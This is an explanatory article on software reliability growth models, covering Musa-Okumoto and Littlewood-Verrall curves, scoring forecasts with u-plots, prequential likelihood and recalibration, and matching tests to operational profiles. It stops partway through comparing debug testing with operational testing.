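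Musa and Okumoto published a model in 1984 in which early repairs help more than later ones. They assumed that failure intensity decreases exponentially with the expected number of failures so far:

λ = λ0 exp(−θm)

Here λ0 is the initial failure intensity and θ is the proportion by which it drops with each failure, if that proportion is small. A graph of the logarithm of λ against m is a straight line, which is close to the pattern that Nagel and Skrivan had seen. To express the failure intensity in terms of time, replace λ with dm/dt and solve, which gives

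m(t) = (1/θ) ln(λ0θt + 1)

λ(t) = λ0/(λ0θt + 1)

The logarithm never levels off, so the model implies that the program would fail infinitely many times if it ran forever, even though programmers repair every fault they find. No program contains infinitely many faults when testing begins, although imperfect repairs could keep adding new ones. This implication matters less in practice than it may seem to, because the logarithm grows so slowly. If λ0 is 2 failures an hour and θ is 0.0172, the program would need about 98,000 years of running time to reach its thousandth failure.

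Littlewood and Verrall took a different approach, and treated the effect of each repair as uncertain. Wagner and Fischer (2016), in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, summarise the model. Each gap between failures follows an exponential distribution, as in the Jelinski-Moranda model, but its rate is itself random. The rate for gap i comes from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities, with a shape α and a second parameter ψ(i). The average rate is α/ψ(i). A simple choice for the second parameter is

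ψ(i) = β0 + β1i

so the rate falls on average as i increases, provided β1 is positive. Averaging over all the possible rates gives the probability that gap i will last longer than t:

P(T_i > t) = [ψ(i)/(ψ(i) + t)]^α

For example, if α is 2 and ψ rises from 20 to 40 between the first gap and the second, the average rate halves from 0.1 to 0.05 failures an hour. There is still a 26 per cent chance that the second gap has a higher rate than the first, which would mean that the repair had made the program worse. The model therefore allows for harmful repairs, and for large differences between one repair and the next, such as those in program A1. It does not count faults. In the model another failure always occurs eventually, so, like Musa and Okumoto's, it has no upper limit on the number of failures.

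Shigeru Yamada and colleagues were more concerned with the testers. They argued in 1983 that people get better at finding faults as they learn about a program, so the cumulative number of failures should rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Karanta gives their S-shaped curve as

m(t) = N[1 − (1 + βt) exp(−βt)]

where N is the total number of faults, which is finite, and β controls how fast testers find them. The failure intensity is Nβ²t exp(−βt). It starts at zero, peaks at time 1/β and then declines. If N is 100 and β is 0.04 an hour, the average fault takes 50 hours to find, as it does in a Goel-Okumoto model with b equal to 0.02. After ten hours, though, the S-shaped curve predicts only 6 failures, whereas Goel and Okumoto's predicts 18.

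A program full of faults isn't perfectly reliable on its first day of testing, so an initial failure intensity of zero must reflect what the testers were doing. The curve may describe a project's records well, especially if they use calendar time and testing started slowly. But during its early rise, the curve doesn't estimate how often the program would fail for a customer.

### Miller's common framework

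In 1986 Douglas Miller showed that many of these models are special cases of a single, more general model. Lyu explains that it starts from individual faults. Fault number a has its own rate λ_a, and the time before it first causes a failure follows an exponential distribution. Testers see these times in order, from shortest to longest, which is why Miller called his framework exponential order statistics. The chance that a fault has caused a failure by time t is 1 − exp(−λ_a t), so the expected number of failures and the failure intensity are

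m(t) = Σ [1 − exp(−λ_a t)]

λ(t) = Σ λ_a exp(−λ_a t)

where the sums run over all the faults. A modeller then only has to choose a set of rates. N equal rates give the Jelinski-Moranda model, and a random number of equal rates, with a Poisson distribution, gives Goel and Okumoto's. Littlewood proposed a model in 1981 with a fixed number of faults whose rates vary according to a gamma distribution. In that model, the program becomes more reliable during testing partly because fewer faults remain, and partly because any fault that has survived a long test probably has a low rate.

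The Musa-Okumoto curve requires infinitely many faults, most of them extremely rare. With θ equal to 0.0172, every tenfold range of low rates contains about 134 faults. For instance, about 134 faults would each appear once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, and about 134 more would each appear once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. The total failure intensity is still finite, because each range of rarer faults contributes a tenth as much as the range before it.

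Wagner and Fischer spaced their faults in a similar way, using a geometric sequence in which each fault's rate is a fixed multiple d of the previous one. They cited the NASA experiments in support, but based the sequence on older projects at Siemens, where d was between 0.92 and 0.96, so each fault's rate was only 4 to 8 per cent lower than the one before. In most of the NASA programs, the failure probability fell by 39 to 78 per cent with each repair. The geometric pattern therefore seems to carry over from small programs to large ones better than the rate of decline does.

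Yamada's curve does not fit the framework, because if each fault has a constant rate until someone removes it, the failure intensity can only fall, whatever the rates are. Littlewood and Verrall's model doesn't quite fit either, because a repair can increase the rate, but Lyu notes that Musa and Okumoto analysed it using a smooth curve for the expected number of failures.

Miller also proved that a single history of failures is not enough to distinguish the different types of model. For example, a program might have exactly 100 faults in one model and a random number in another. If a project happens to have 100 faults, both models describe it equally well, and nobody will repeat the project to see whether the number changes. The same problem applies to models with fixed and random rates. Nagel and Skrivan could estimate the rates of individual faults because they ran each program fifty times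 from the same starting point, which no ordinary project does.

Nagel and colleagues reached a related conclusion, that the number of remaining faults cannot be determined from the failure intensity. Suppose a program's failure intensity is 10 failures per thousand hours at first, 6 after one repair and 4 after the next. The two repaired faults must have had rates of 4 and 2. The remaining 4 could come from one fault with a rate of 4 or from four hundred faults with rates of 0.01, and the program would have behaved identically up to that point in either case. They therefore removed the number of faults from their equations and estimated only the failure intensity at each stage. Since a successful repair cannot raise the failure intensity, their estimate for the current stage also served as an upper limit for the next. In all 14 cases they checked, the limit was higher than the observed rate,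 though often much higher.

Lyu draws a more favourable conclusion about the equal-rate models. If a program has N faults whose rates have an average of r and a variance of s², then

m(t) ≈ N(1 − exp(−rt)) − ½Ns²t² exp(−rt)

The first term is the Goel-Okumoto curve. Lyu argues that this curve is therefore a first approximation to every model with finitely many faults, which helps explain why it has worked well on many projects despite its unrealistic assumption that all faults have the same rate. The argument is sound when the rates are fairly similar, because s² is then small and the second term has little effect. It gives little reassurance about a product like the one in Adams's table, where the rates differ by a factor of 3,000 and the equal-rate curve is far off by the time half the faults are gone.

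### Two models that agree at 50 hours

An engineer may not be able to avoid these questions by choosing whichever curve fits the failures best, as the next example shows. One program follows the Goel-Okumoto model, with a = 100 faults and b = 0.02 an hour. Another follows the Musa-Okumoto model, with λ0 = 2 failures an hour and θ = 0.0172. The table gives the failure intensity of each program, with the expected number of failures so far in brackets.

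| Hours of testing | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto | Ratio of intensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 (0) | 2.00 (0) | 1.0 |
| 25 | 1.21 (39) | 1.08 (36) | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.74 (63) | 0.74 (58) | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.27 (86) | 0.45 (87) | 1.7 |
| 200 | 0.037 (98) | 0.25 (120) | 6.9 |
| 300 | 0.0050 (100) | 0.18 (141) | 36 |

After 50 hours, the two models give the same failure intensity, and their expected numbers of failures differ by only 5. The actual number could easily vary by about 8 in either direction by chance, so an engineer who had seen 60 failures would have no good reason to prefer one model to the other. Even at 100 hours, the expected totals are almost identical.

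The difference becomes obvious between 100 and 150 hours, when the Goel-Okumoto program should fail about 9 times and the Musa-Okumoto program about 19 times. By 300 hours, the Musa-Okumoto program's failure intensity is 36 times that of the Goel-Okumoto program. Its chance of running for another ten hours without a failure is then 18 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the Goel-Okumoto program. An engineer on a real project would keep refitting both models, which would bring their forecasts closer together as evidence accumulated. But this helps only if testing continues long enough, and engineers often use these models to decide whether they can stop testing.

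At 50 hours, both models give the same failure intensity. Goel and Okumoto's model predicts that about 37 more faults will be found, while Musa and Okumoto's puts no limit on the number. Testing would bring the failure intensity down to 0.01 an hour at 265 hours according to the first model, and at about 5,800 hours according to the second.

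## How accurate were the models' predictions?

Two models can fit the same failures equally well and still make different predictions. To find out which predicts better, an engineer can set aside the later part of a failure record, forecast it from the earlier part, and compare the forecasts with what happened. Few early modellers did this. According to Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models*, every early paper introduced its own model and tested it only by how well it fit a small amount of data.

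In the 1980s Bev Littlewood and his colleagues at City University in London began to test forecasts systematically. Littlewood (1989) reported in *Forecasting Software Reliability* that several models gave markedly different predictions when the group applied them to real data. The group found no model that an engineer could trust on every project, but they found a way to measure a model's errors on one project and correct for them.

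### Fitting and forecasting

A model fits well if its curve passes close to failures that have already happened. This is a weak test of its predictions, because the modeller chose the parameters to fit those failures. In the earlier worked example, with a fifth gap of 50 hours, the Jelinski-Moranda model forecast that the program would never fail again, and a single further failure would prove that forecast wrong.

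In a forecasting test, the engineer fits the model to the first i − 1 gaps between failures and forecasts a probability distribution for gap i. After the next failure, the engineer records how well the forecast matched the actual gap, adds that gap to the data, and refits the model to make the next forecast, so each forecast uses only data available when it was made.

A single forecast is still hard to judge. If the fifth gap is 30 hours instead of 50, the same model forecasts an average wait of 67 hours for the next failure. If the program then fails after 20 hours, the forecast may have been sound, since a quarter of waits with that average are 20 hours or shorter. Nobody can observe the true failure intensity, and each forecast has only one outcome, so the evidence has to come from a series of forecasts.

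Littlewood's group also argued for testing the whole prediction system, which consists of the model, the method of estimating its parameters, and the procedure that turns the estimates into a forecast. A bad choice in any of the three can lead to poor forecasts. Littlewood and Sofer had shown how much the estimation method matters when they replaced maximum likelihood with a Bayesian method and got better forecasts from almost the same model.

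The third part also affects the forecast. Suppose an engineer is sure that the program above began with six faults, so one remains, and wants to know the chance that the program will run for another 200 hours without failing. Putting the best estimate of the fault's rate into the formula gives 5 per cent. Averaging over all the plausible rates, with the same uninformative prior as before, gives nearly 10 per cent. Both forecasts use the same model and data, so a test that found one too pessimistic would not show that the model was wrong.

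### How to build a u-plot

*Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* (Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood, 1986) sets out two main tools for scoring forecasts. One, the u-plot, shows whether a series of forecasts was systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Write F_i(t) for the forecast probability that gap i will last no longer than t hours. When the gap turns out to be t_i hours, calculate

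u_i = F_i(t_i)

The value u is the forecast probability that the failure would come when it did or earlier. In the 67-hour example, a failure after 20 hours gives u = 1 − exp(−20/67), or 0.26.

If the forecasts are right, u should be below 0.1 a tenth of the time, below 0.5 half the time, and so on. The values should look like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, even though every forecast was different. Each forecast has only one outcome, but the u values are all on the same scale, so the engineer can pool them to judge the forecasts together.

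The next table gives five invented forecasts, each an exponential distribution with the average shown.

| Forecast average gap | Actual gap | u |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 6 hours | 0.14 |
| 50 hours | 35 hours | 0.50 |
| 60 hours | 12 hours | 0.18 |
| 70 hours | 60 hours | 0.58 |
| 80 hours | 22 hours | 0.24 |

The u-plot is a staircase drawn over a horizontal axis from 0 to 1. It starts at height 0 and rises by one-fifth at each of the sorted values, 0.14, 0.18, 0.24, 0.50 and 0.58, until it reaches 1. For a long series of correct forecasts, the staircase would lie close to the diagonal from bottom left to top right.

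Here the staircase lies mostly above the diagonal because too many of the values are small. Failures came sooner than the model predicted, so it was too optimistic. A model that is too pessimistic produces a staircase below the diagonal. The usual summary is the largest vertical distance between the staircase and the diagonal, known as the Kolmogorov distance. Here it is 0.42, at the point where the staircase is at 1 and the diagonal is at 0.58.

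Five forecasts are weak evidence, however. Even an unbiased forecaster would get a distance of 0.42 or more from five forecasts about a quarter of the time. Over 86 forecasts, such a forecaster would exceed 0.15 only about 4 per cent of the time.

### Prequential likelihood

A forecaster can have a perfect u-plot and still be nearly useless. Suppose the gaps between a program's failures average 10 hours for the first half of the failures and 100 hours for the second half. A forecaster who ignores the improvement could issue the same forecast every time, an equal mixture of the two distributions. The u values would be evenly spread over the whole record, but only because forecasts that were much too optimistic in the first half were offset by forecasts that were much too pessimistic in the second.

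The 1986 paper also used a y-plot to catch errors of this kind. It converts each u into −ln(1 − u). If the forecasts are right, the converted values behave like the gaps between failures of a program that is not changing. The engineer adds them up in order, plots the running total as a share of the final total, and compares the plot with another diagonal. The lazy forecaster's running total would rise slowly at first and quickly later, which would show that the forecasts missed a trend.

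The group's other main tool was prequential likelihood, from "predictive" and "sequential". It scores each forecast by the probability density it gave, in advance, to the gap that then occurred, and multiplies the scores:

PL = ∏ f_i(t_i)

where f_i is the forecast density for gap i. The formula looks like the ordinary likelihood that modellers maximise when they fit parameters. In an ordinary likelihood, though, the parameters come from the same data they are scored on, whereas here each f_i depends only on earlier gaps.

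The score is useful for comparing two prediction systems, A and B, by the ratio of A's score to B's. If the ratio keeps growing as failures come in, A is forecasting better than B. A single score has no meaning by itself, since measuring time in minutes instead of hours changes it.

In the worked example, the fit with six initial faults forecasts an average wait of 67 hours, and the fit with infinitely many forecasts 19 hours. If the next wait is 20 hours, the 19-hour forecast scores 1.7 times as high as the 67-hour one. If it is 120 hours, the 67-hour forecast scores about 23 times as high as the other. After 20 forecasts, the lazy forecaster's combined score will typically be about a thousandth of that of a rival who knows the correct average in each half.

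Prequential likelihood severely penalizes forecasts that rule out something that then happens. The maximum likelihood version of Jelinski-Moranda gave zero density to any future failure whenever it implied that no faults remained, as it did for System 3. When the program failed again, the product of the model's forecast densities became zero, however good its other forecasts had been. The severe penalty seems reasonable, because an engineer who had believed the forecast would have stopped testing.

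*Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (Littlewood, 2025) describes the u-plot as a kind of absolute assessment of one model's accuracy, and prequential likelihood as a way of selecting the best of several models for a particular data set. A model selected by prequential likelihood may still predict poorly.

### Correcting a model with its past errors

The u-plot can also improve forecasts. If a model has been too optimistic by a consistent amount, an engineer can assume the error will continue and adjust the next forecast to correct for it. Littlewood's group called this recalibration.

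Suppose that after 20 forecasts, 10 of the u values are below 0.3 and 15 are below 0.5. This means that when the forecast chance of a failure within a given time was 30 per cent, a failure occurred 50 per cent of the time, and when the forecast chance was 50 per cent, a failure occurred 75 per cent of the time. The model now forecasts an average wait of 67 hours, which implies a 30 per cent chance of a failure within 24 hours and a 50 per cent chance within 46 hours. Recalibration raises these chances to 50 and 75 per cent.

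In general, if G is the u-plot of the forecasts so far, with its steps joined into a continuous line, the recalibrated forecast is

F*_i(t) = G[F_i(t)]

The engineer updates G after every failure. Because G uses only earlier outcomes, the recalibrated predictions are genuine forecasts, and the engineer can check whether the correction helped by scoring them with a new u-plot and a new prequential likelihood.

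Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues tested the method in *Recalibrating software reliability models* (1990). They made 86 successive forecasts on a data set called S1. The Jelinski-Moranda model was too optimistic, with a u-plot distance of 0.205. An unbiased forecaster would reach that distance only about once in a thousand times. The Littlewood-Verrall model was too pessimistic, with a distance of 0.150.

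| Model | Error on S1 | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda | Too optimistic | 0.205 | 0.119 |
| Littlewood-Verrall | Too pessimistic | 0.150 | 0.089 |

Recalibration cut both distances by about two-fifths. An unbiased forecaster would get a distance of at least 0.119 by chance about one time in six, and at least 0.089 about half the time, so little evidence of bias remained in either model. Jelinski-Moranda was still slightly worse than Littlewood-Verrall after recalibration, so the choice of model still mattered.

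On another data set, SS3, all nine models that the group tried forecast badly. Seven of them gave nearly the same forecasts, which an engineer with no way to score them might reasonably have taken as confirmation. Models that share assumptions can share errors, so adding more of them to the comparison does not help. Recalibration more than halved the u-plot distance of every model on SS3, because their errors, though large, were consistent.

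Recalibration's main requirement is that the relation between forecast and truth changes slowly, so that past errors help predict the next one. It would not help the lazy forecaster, whose u-plot for the whole record is already close to the diagonal. It also would not help in the weeks after a test team switched to a new kind of test, if the switch changed the direction of the model's errors.

The correction also needs a fair number of past forecasts. In the example with 20, the corrected figure of 75 per cent has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. These tests concern only the next failure. A manager deciding whether to release a program needs to know how it will behave over months, and a model that is good at forecasting the time to the next failure may still predict poorly that far ahead.

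### Later forecasting tests

In *Software Reliability Growth Models*, Wood (1996) used system test data from Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines, to predict how many defects would remain in a product after testing. Models based on execution time gave the best results, while those based on calendar time gave no credible predictions. This supports Musa's argument for measuring processor time, and it suggests that the dates of bug reports alone may not be enough to make credible predictions.

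Since then, most researchers have had the dates of bug reports to work with. In the largest study of open-source software, *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022) collected about 384,000 reported defects in 88 projects from the code-hosting site GitHub and fitted nine models to each project. Their main measure was R², the share of the variation in the cumulative number of defects that a fitted curve accounts for. Average R² ranged from 0.896 to 0.979, and they concluded that the models applied well to open-source projects.

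An R² of this size is weak evidence for a model, because almost any smooth rising curve will score highly against a cumulative count, which can only rise. If the cumulative number of failures grows in proportion to the square root of time, the program is steadily improving. A straight line, which implies no improvement, still fits this record with an R² of 0.96. By the end of the record, the line's failure intensity is 60 per cent too high, and the error grows if the engineer extends the line further.

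Mičko and colleagues acknowledge that a model can fit well but predict badly, and they left prediction for later work. They cite an earlier study of five open-source projects in which the Weibull model, a flexible curve borrowed from hardware reliability, had the best fit of the models compared and the worst predictions. Their own rankings by fit also varied between groups of projects. Yamada's S-shaped curve had the worst fit of the nine models overall, but on operating-system tools its average R² was 0.987, well above that of Goel and Okumoto's model. When the researchers grouped projects by number of faults, the order of the models changed almost completely from one group to the next.

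In September 2025, Kim, Ryu and Baik's *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling* tested forecasts on 60 data sets. They fitted six classical curves to the first half of each data set and used the best-fitting one to forecast the cumulative number of failures throughout the second half. The median error was 15.5 per cent.

They compared this with a neural network trained only on artificial failure records. They generated the records from four of the classical models, added a little noise, and trained the network on those most similar in shape to the record of the project being predicted. Its median error was 11.9 per cent, slightly better than the 12.6 per cent of a similar network trained on real projects. It beat the best-fitting classical curve on 38 data sets, tied on one and lost on 21. Since the network learned only from curves that the classical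 models produced, its advantage must come from how it chose and extended a curve, not from any new knowledge of how software fails.

The 15.5 per cent error understates the error in predicting future failures, because the total includes failures that had already happened when the forecast was made. If testers have seen 80 failures by the halfway point and will see 100 by the end, a forecast of 115 is only 15 per cent too high, but it predicts 35 further failures instead of 20. Kim and colleagues also chose each classical curve by its fit, a practice that Littlewood's group had warned about. All six of their curves level off at a finite number of failures, so the test provides no evidence about the Musa-Okumoto or Littlewood-Verrall models. The test also produced no probabilities, so its results can't be used to draw a u-plot.

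Failures are even harder to predict in software that changes every week. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting*, studied seven years of outages in machine-learning services that run on billions of devices. Simple one-parameter curves did not describe the outages accurately, partly because developers were adding and removing faults at different rates. Yim instead used general forecasting methods, including a large model trained on many kinds of time series. That model's forecasts of the total number of outages each month were the best, with accuracy 1.3 to 12.4 per cent higher than the runner-up's. When Yim divided the outages by cause, no method was best for all eight causes. Yim did not include the growth models in the forecasting comparison, so the study gives evidence about where they fit poorly but does not directly test their predictions.

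### Jones and Littlewood, 2025

Derek Jones, who writes the Shape of Code blog, read many papers on models based on processor time but found none that compared the predicted time to the next fault with the actual time. He reported this in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (Jones, 2025), posted on 24 February 2025 to a mailing list for system safety specialists. He described "something of a cottage industry" of papers fitting distributions to historical data, but said researchers seemed reluctant to compare predictions with what happened, and asked whether this was perhaps because the results were not very good.

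Littlewood, by then an emeritus professor, replied the same day, "Perhaps you have not been looking in the right places, Derek!" He had published ways of making such comparisons in a leading journal about forty years earlier, and he pointed Jones to the 1986 and 1990 papers. But he agreed with much of the complaint. He wrote that published data were still scarce, and that he had stopped working on growth models many years before because the field had become "a cottage industry producing new models with small tweaks". As far as he could see, the new models were only very slightly more accurate.

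Littlewood was right that the tests existed, but they don't answer Jones's broader point. In *Good enough reliability models*, a December 2024 post on Shape of Code, Jones had asked whether researchers had ever found a general model good enough to use on a new system. He concluded that there was too little data to say that any model consistently predicted better than the others. Littlewood's methods let an engineer choose and correct a model for one program, rather than supplying a general one, and they need that program to have failed often enough to provide a record of errors. They are a real achievement, but they are least useful early in testing or for a program that rarely fails.

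There are now about as many models as data sets to test them on. Yim counts more than a hundred growth models. Musa published 16 data sets in 1979, a handbook Lyu edited in 1996 had 44, and the largest compilation Kim and colleagues know of has 127, many short, noisy or incomplete. According to Shape of Code, nearly all the data behind the models come from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s, when the organisations paying for software saw the benefit of collecting such records.

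With so many models and so few data sets, some new models will look better by luck. Suppose a variant is no better than the original and has an even chance of beating it on any one data set. If it is tested on three independent data sets, it has a one in eight chance of winning on all of them. If researchers try a hundred such variants, about a dozen should do this, and those are the most likely to be published. Lucky wins are even more likely if researchers score the variants by fit, because an extra parameter almost always improves the fit.

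Jones has since tried to learn more from the existing data. In January 2026 he told the same mailing list about a model of the time until users next report a new fault. Another member called it "curve-fitting of poorly understood and inaccurate data". Jones replied in *Estimating time to next fault report* (2026) that his model was the simplest available. He conceded that real data were unlikely to meet any of its assumptions, including that the number of users stays constant and nobody changes the program.

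In April he tried counting repeat reports instead. If users keep reporting faults that are already known, perhaps few unknown ones remain. Shape of Code's *Predicting reports of new faults by counting past reports* (2026) assumes that fault rates vary according to an exponential distribution, and gives the expected number of repeat reports between new fault k and the next new one as

k(2N − k − 1) / [(N − k)(N − k − 1)]

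Here N includes every fault that users could ever report, known or unknown. For a program with 100 such faults, half of them already reported, this is about 3. With 200 faults, 50 of them reported, it is about 0.8. The standard deviation in the first case is 3.6, so seeing no repeats would be unremarkable in either program. Jones concluded that the random variation completely swamps the signal. Many projects also could not supply the counts, since some reporting systems discourage duplicates by showing users similar problems before they submit a report. Researchers who share fault data often have not recorded the duplicates either.

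## Can tests be chosen to match real use?

A forecast based on test failures will hold after release only if customers use the program much as the testers did. In 1993 John Musa published a procedure for making tests resemble real use. It starts from an operational profile, which lists the operations users perform and the probability of each. Testers who draw random tests from an accurate profile can estimate how often customers will see failures, although they may find fewer faults than testers who go looking for them.

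### One program, two failure intensities

Suppose two offices use the same billing program, which performs three operations.

| Operation | Chance of failure per run | Share of runs, Office A | Share of runs, Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a bill | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Change an address | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Merge two accounts | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The overall chance of failure is found by multiplying each operation's share by its chance of failure and adding the results. For Office A, this is 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.00029 failures per run. For Office B, it is 0.30 × 0.001 + 0.20 × 0.02, or 0.0043, about fifteen times as many. If each office performs 100 operations in an hour of running time, their failure intensities are 0.029 and 0.43 failures an hour.

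Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, put this in general terms. They give every possible input t a probability Q(t) of occurring in use. The chance θ that a run fails is the sum of Q(t) over all the inputs that cause failures, and the chance of N successful runs in a row is

R(N) = (1 − θ)^N

Office A has a 75 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, and Office B has a 1.3 per cent chance. Both run the same code, so these figures depend on how each office uses the program as well as on the program itself. A tester who ran the three operations equally often would measure 0.007 failures per run, which is wrong for both offices.

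The value of a repair also depends on who uses the program. Fixing the address operation would remove 31 per cent of Office A's failures but only 7 per cent of Office B's.

Littlewood wrote in 2000 that reliability models could not use tests of a program in one environment to predict its reliability in another. The table suggests that an engineer who knows the failure rate of each operation can partly get around this by weighting those rates by the new office's proportions of operations. But the chance that a merge fails depends on which accounts people merge, and Office B may merge more complicated ones.

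### From customers to test cases

*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Williams and Musa, 2014) sets out Musa's procedure in five steps. Its example is Fone Follower, a service that forwards a subscriber's phone calls and faxes to wherever the subscriber is.

1. Identify everyone and everything that can start an operation. The team sorts customers, meaning the organisations or people who buy the product, into types with similar businesses, then works out what types of user each has. Fone Follower's customers are telephone companies, and its users include subscribers and system administrators. The telephone network also starts operations, as does Fone Follower itself.
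2. List the operations that each of them starts, such as entering a phone number or processing a fax call. As a rough guide, each operation should differ from the others by more than 100 lines of code, so that testing it is likely to reveal different faults.
3. Ask an expert on each type of user to check the list. It will typically have between 20 and several hundred entries.
4. Find out how often each operation occurs, from system logs, business records or an earlier release.
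5. Divide each rate by the total. If the system performs 100,000 operations an hour and 17,000 of them are fax calls, the probability of a fax call is 0.17.

Williams and Musa estimate that the work takes about half an hour of staff time per operation, and say it usually takes one or two weeks for a small product.

The team then allocates its test cases in the same proportions. Musa describes this in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, using Fone Follower, an example he says he adapted from a real AT&T project. The team had 500 test cases and allocated 17 per cent of them, or 85, to processing fax calls. Slides by Musa (1999) list a probability of 0.18 for ordinary voice calls to a subscriber who has no pager and answers the phone, so those calls would get 90 test cases.

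Within an operation, testers divide the inputs into classes that the program should process differently, and choose each class with equal probability. For a fax call, one class is forwarding to a local number. Equal probabilities are simple to use, but they make the tests match real use less closely. If there are four classes and 80 per cent of real faxes go to local numbers, only about a quarter of the test faxes will.

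Testers first run new test cases one at a time. They then run many together, starting them at random moments and choosing operations according to the profile. This second stage is closer to real use, and testers enter its failures into a reliability growth model. Musa warns that failure intensity can appear to rise during testing because the mix of tests has changed, which he considers a sign of a poor test process.

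A large product may need more than one profile, because customers install it in different ways. *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability* (Juhlin, 1992) divided profiles at AT&T into a configuration profile, for how customers set up the system, and a usage profile, for what they do with it. The aim was to reduce the wide variation among customers to a set of test environments that a commercial project could build.

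### Cleanroom and the order of operations

Harlan Mills and his colleagues at IBM made random testing part of a stricter method called Cleanroom. Programmers check their code by mathematical reasoning and generally do not debug it by running it. A separate team then does statistical usage testing, which means running tests drawn at random from the expected pattern of use and estimating reliability from the results.

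Supporters of Cleanroom argued that careful reasoning prevents most of the faults that programmers would otherwise find while debugging, and that random tests find the rest roughly in order of how often they would affect users. Frankl and colleagues report that the idea of giving up debugging deeply disturbed experienced developers of software such as flight controls. They also report that the testing specialist Boris Beizer said Cleanroom led to "false confidence". Case studies had not settled the argument, because teams applied such methods with varying care and varying results.

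A list of operations and their probabilities leaves out the order in which people do things. TMAP, a guide to software testing, says that a profile should include how likely the user is to take a given action when the system is in a given condition. A Markov-chain usage model provides these probabilities, which depend only on the current state. To generate a test, a computer starts at the beginning of a session and picks each action at random, using the probabilities for the current state, until the session ends.

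The order of operations can matter a great deal. Suppose subscribers to a forwarding service only enter and edit phone numbers. Their next operation is an edit 10 per cent of the time after they enter a number and half the time after they edit one, perhaps because they are still correcting a mistake. In the long run, one operation in six is an edit.

Suppose the program has a fault that appears only on the third edit in a row. In real use, one in every 24 sequences of three operations is all edits. If testers choose each operation independently, giving edits their correct overall probability of one in six, only one sequence in 216 is all edits. Their tests will trigger the fault a ninth as often as real subscribers do, even though the profile has the right proportions. A Markov model avoids this error, but the team has to estimate many more probabilities.

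### Did test results match experience after release?

Littlewood, citing work by Dyer and by Musa, wrote that engineers had done this kind of testing in realistic industrial conditions and that later use had confirmed their predictions. He noted that it is easier to match tests to real use in some industries than in others. Aircraft and nuclear engineers, for instance, have long been able to simulate the conditions in which their systems operate.

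The best-known success story is AT&T's Definity PBX, an office telephone switch. Musa reports that after AT&T applied his methods to the international version, customers reported a tenth as many problems, system testing took half as long and total development time fell by 30 per cent. Thousands of systems ran for two years without a serious service outage.

Other changes may have caused some of these large improvements. *A software reliability engineering success story* (Jensen, 1995) describes several initiatives on the Definity project over about five years, including a switch to building the software in increments. The figures also compare one release with another, so they don't show whether the failure intensity estimated during testing matched the one customers experienced.

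Microsoft later made such a comparison using beta versions, which volunteers try before the official release. Xue, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the Reliability of Mass-Market Software in the Marketplace*, used records from more than three million users of Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each machine, they counted how many times a day applications crashed or stopped responding in the first 15 days after installation. They excluded the machines with the highest and lowest 1 per cent of failure rates, partly because some beta machines were running automated tests that could cause many failures.

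Microsoft fixed thousands of problems during the Vista beta programme, yet each successive version appeared to fail more often than the last, because many volunteers hardly used the early versions. Over a 15-day period, only 6 per cent of machines with the second beta ran ten or more applications that had not come with Windows, compared with 44 per cent of machines after release. About 30 per cent of the beta machines were on for less than a day in total, compared with 8 per cent after release.

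This can hide an improvement. Suppose lightly used machines crash 0.02 times a day and heavily used ones 0.1 times, and 80 per cent of beta machines are lightly used. The average is 0.036 crashes a day. If programmers then cut both rates by a fifth, but only 40 per cent of machines are lightly used after release, the average rises to 0.054 and the program seems about 50 per cent worse.

To correct for this, Xue and colleagues sorted machines into ten groups by the number of applications they ran and how long they were on. They then counted some beta machines more than once, so that each group made up the same share of the beta sample as of a reference sample of ordinary users. The next table shows how far the failure rate of the last beta version differed from that of the released version, before and after the correction. Service Pack 1 was a later update to Vista.

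| Product and failure | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Vista, crashes | 48.5% | 21.9% |
| Vista, hangs | 50.6% | 12.6% |
| Vista Service Pack 1, crashes | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Vista Service Pack 1, hangs | 16.9% | 10.2% |

The Service Pack 1 volunteers already used their machines much as customers did, and the uncorrected estimates were fairly accurate. This suggests that differences in use caused much of the error with Vista. The released version included further repairs, so some of the remaining error may reflect real improvement.

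The Vista figures are not true forecasts, however, because the reference sample came from people who used Vista in the year after its release. For Windows 7, Microsoft used Service Pack 1 customers as a stand-in, which is a fairer test, but the study gives no error figures for the released version. The correction also did not work on data from Microsoft's own employees. Their computers were too standardised to represent the public, and counting some machines more than once cannot make up for kinds of use missing from the sample.

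### Random tests or a search for faults?

Most testers look for failures deliberately, by trying extreme values, unusual combinations and parts of the program they distrust. Frankl and colleagues call this "debug testing", and they call random testing from a profile "operational testing". They asked which would leave a program more reliable after programmers had repaired everything the tests revealed.

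An example from Williams and Musa seems to favour allocating test time in proportion to use. A program has two operations with ten faults each, and users choose the first operation 90 per cent of the time. The team has ten hours and needs one hour to find and fix each fault. If it splits the time equally, five faults remain in each operation, and the total weighted by use is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5, or 5. If it spends nine hours on the first operation and one on the second, the weighted total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9, or 1.8.

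But spending all ten hours on the first operation would be better still, because the total would be 0.1 × 10, or 1. Matching the profile is necessary for measuring reliability directly, but it isn't always the best way to improve reliability.

Frankl and colleagues began with a program that has one fault. (They avoided that word, because programmers can repair the same failure in different ways, and spoke of a "failure region", the set of inputs that a repair puts right.) Let q be the chance that an input in normal use triggers the fault, and d the chance that a debug test does. After T tests, the program's expected chance of failure per run is

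q(1 − q)^T with operational testing

q(1 − d)^T with debug testing

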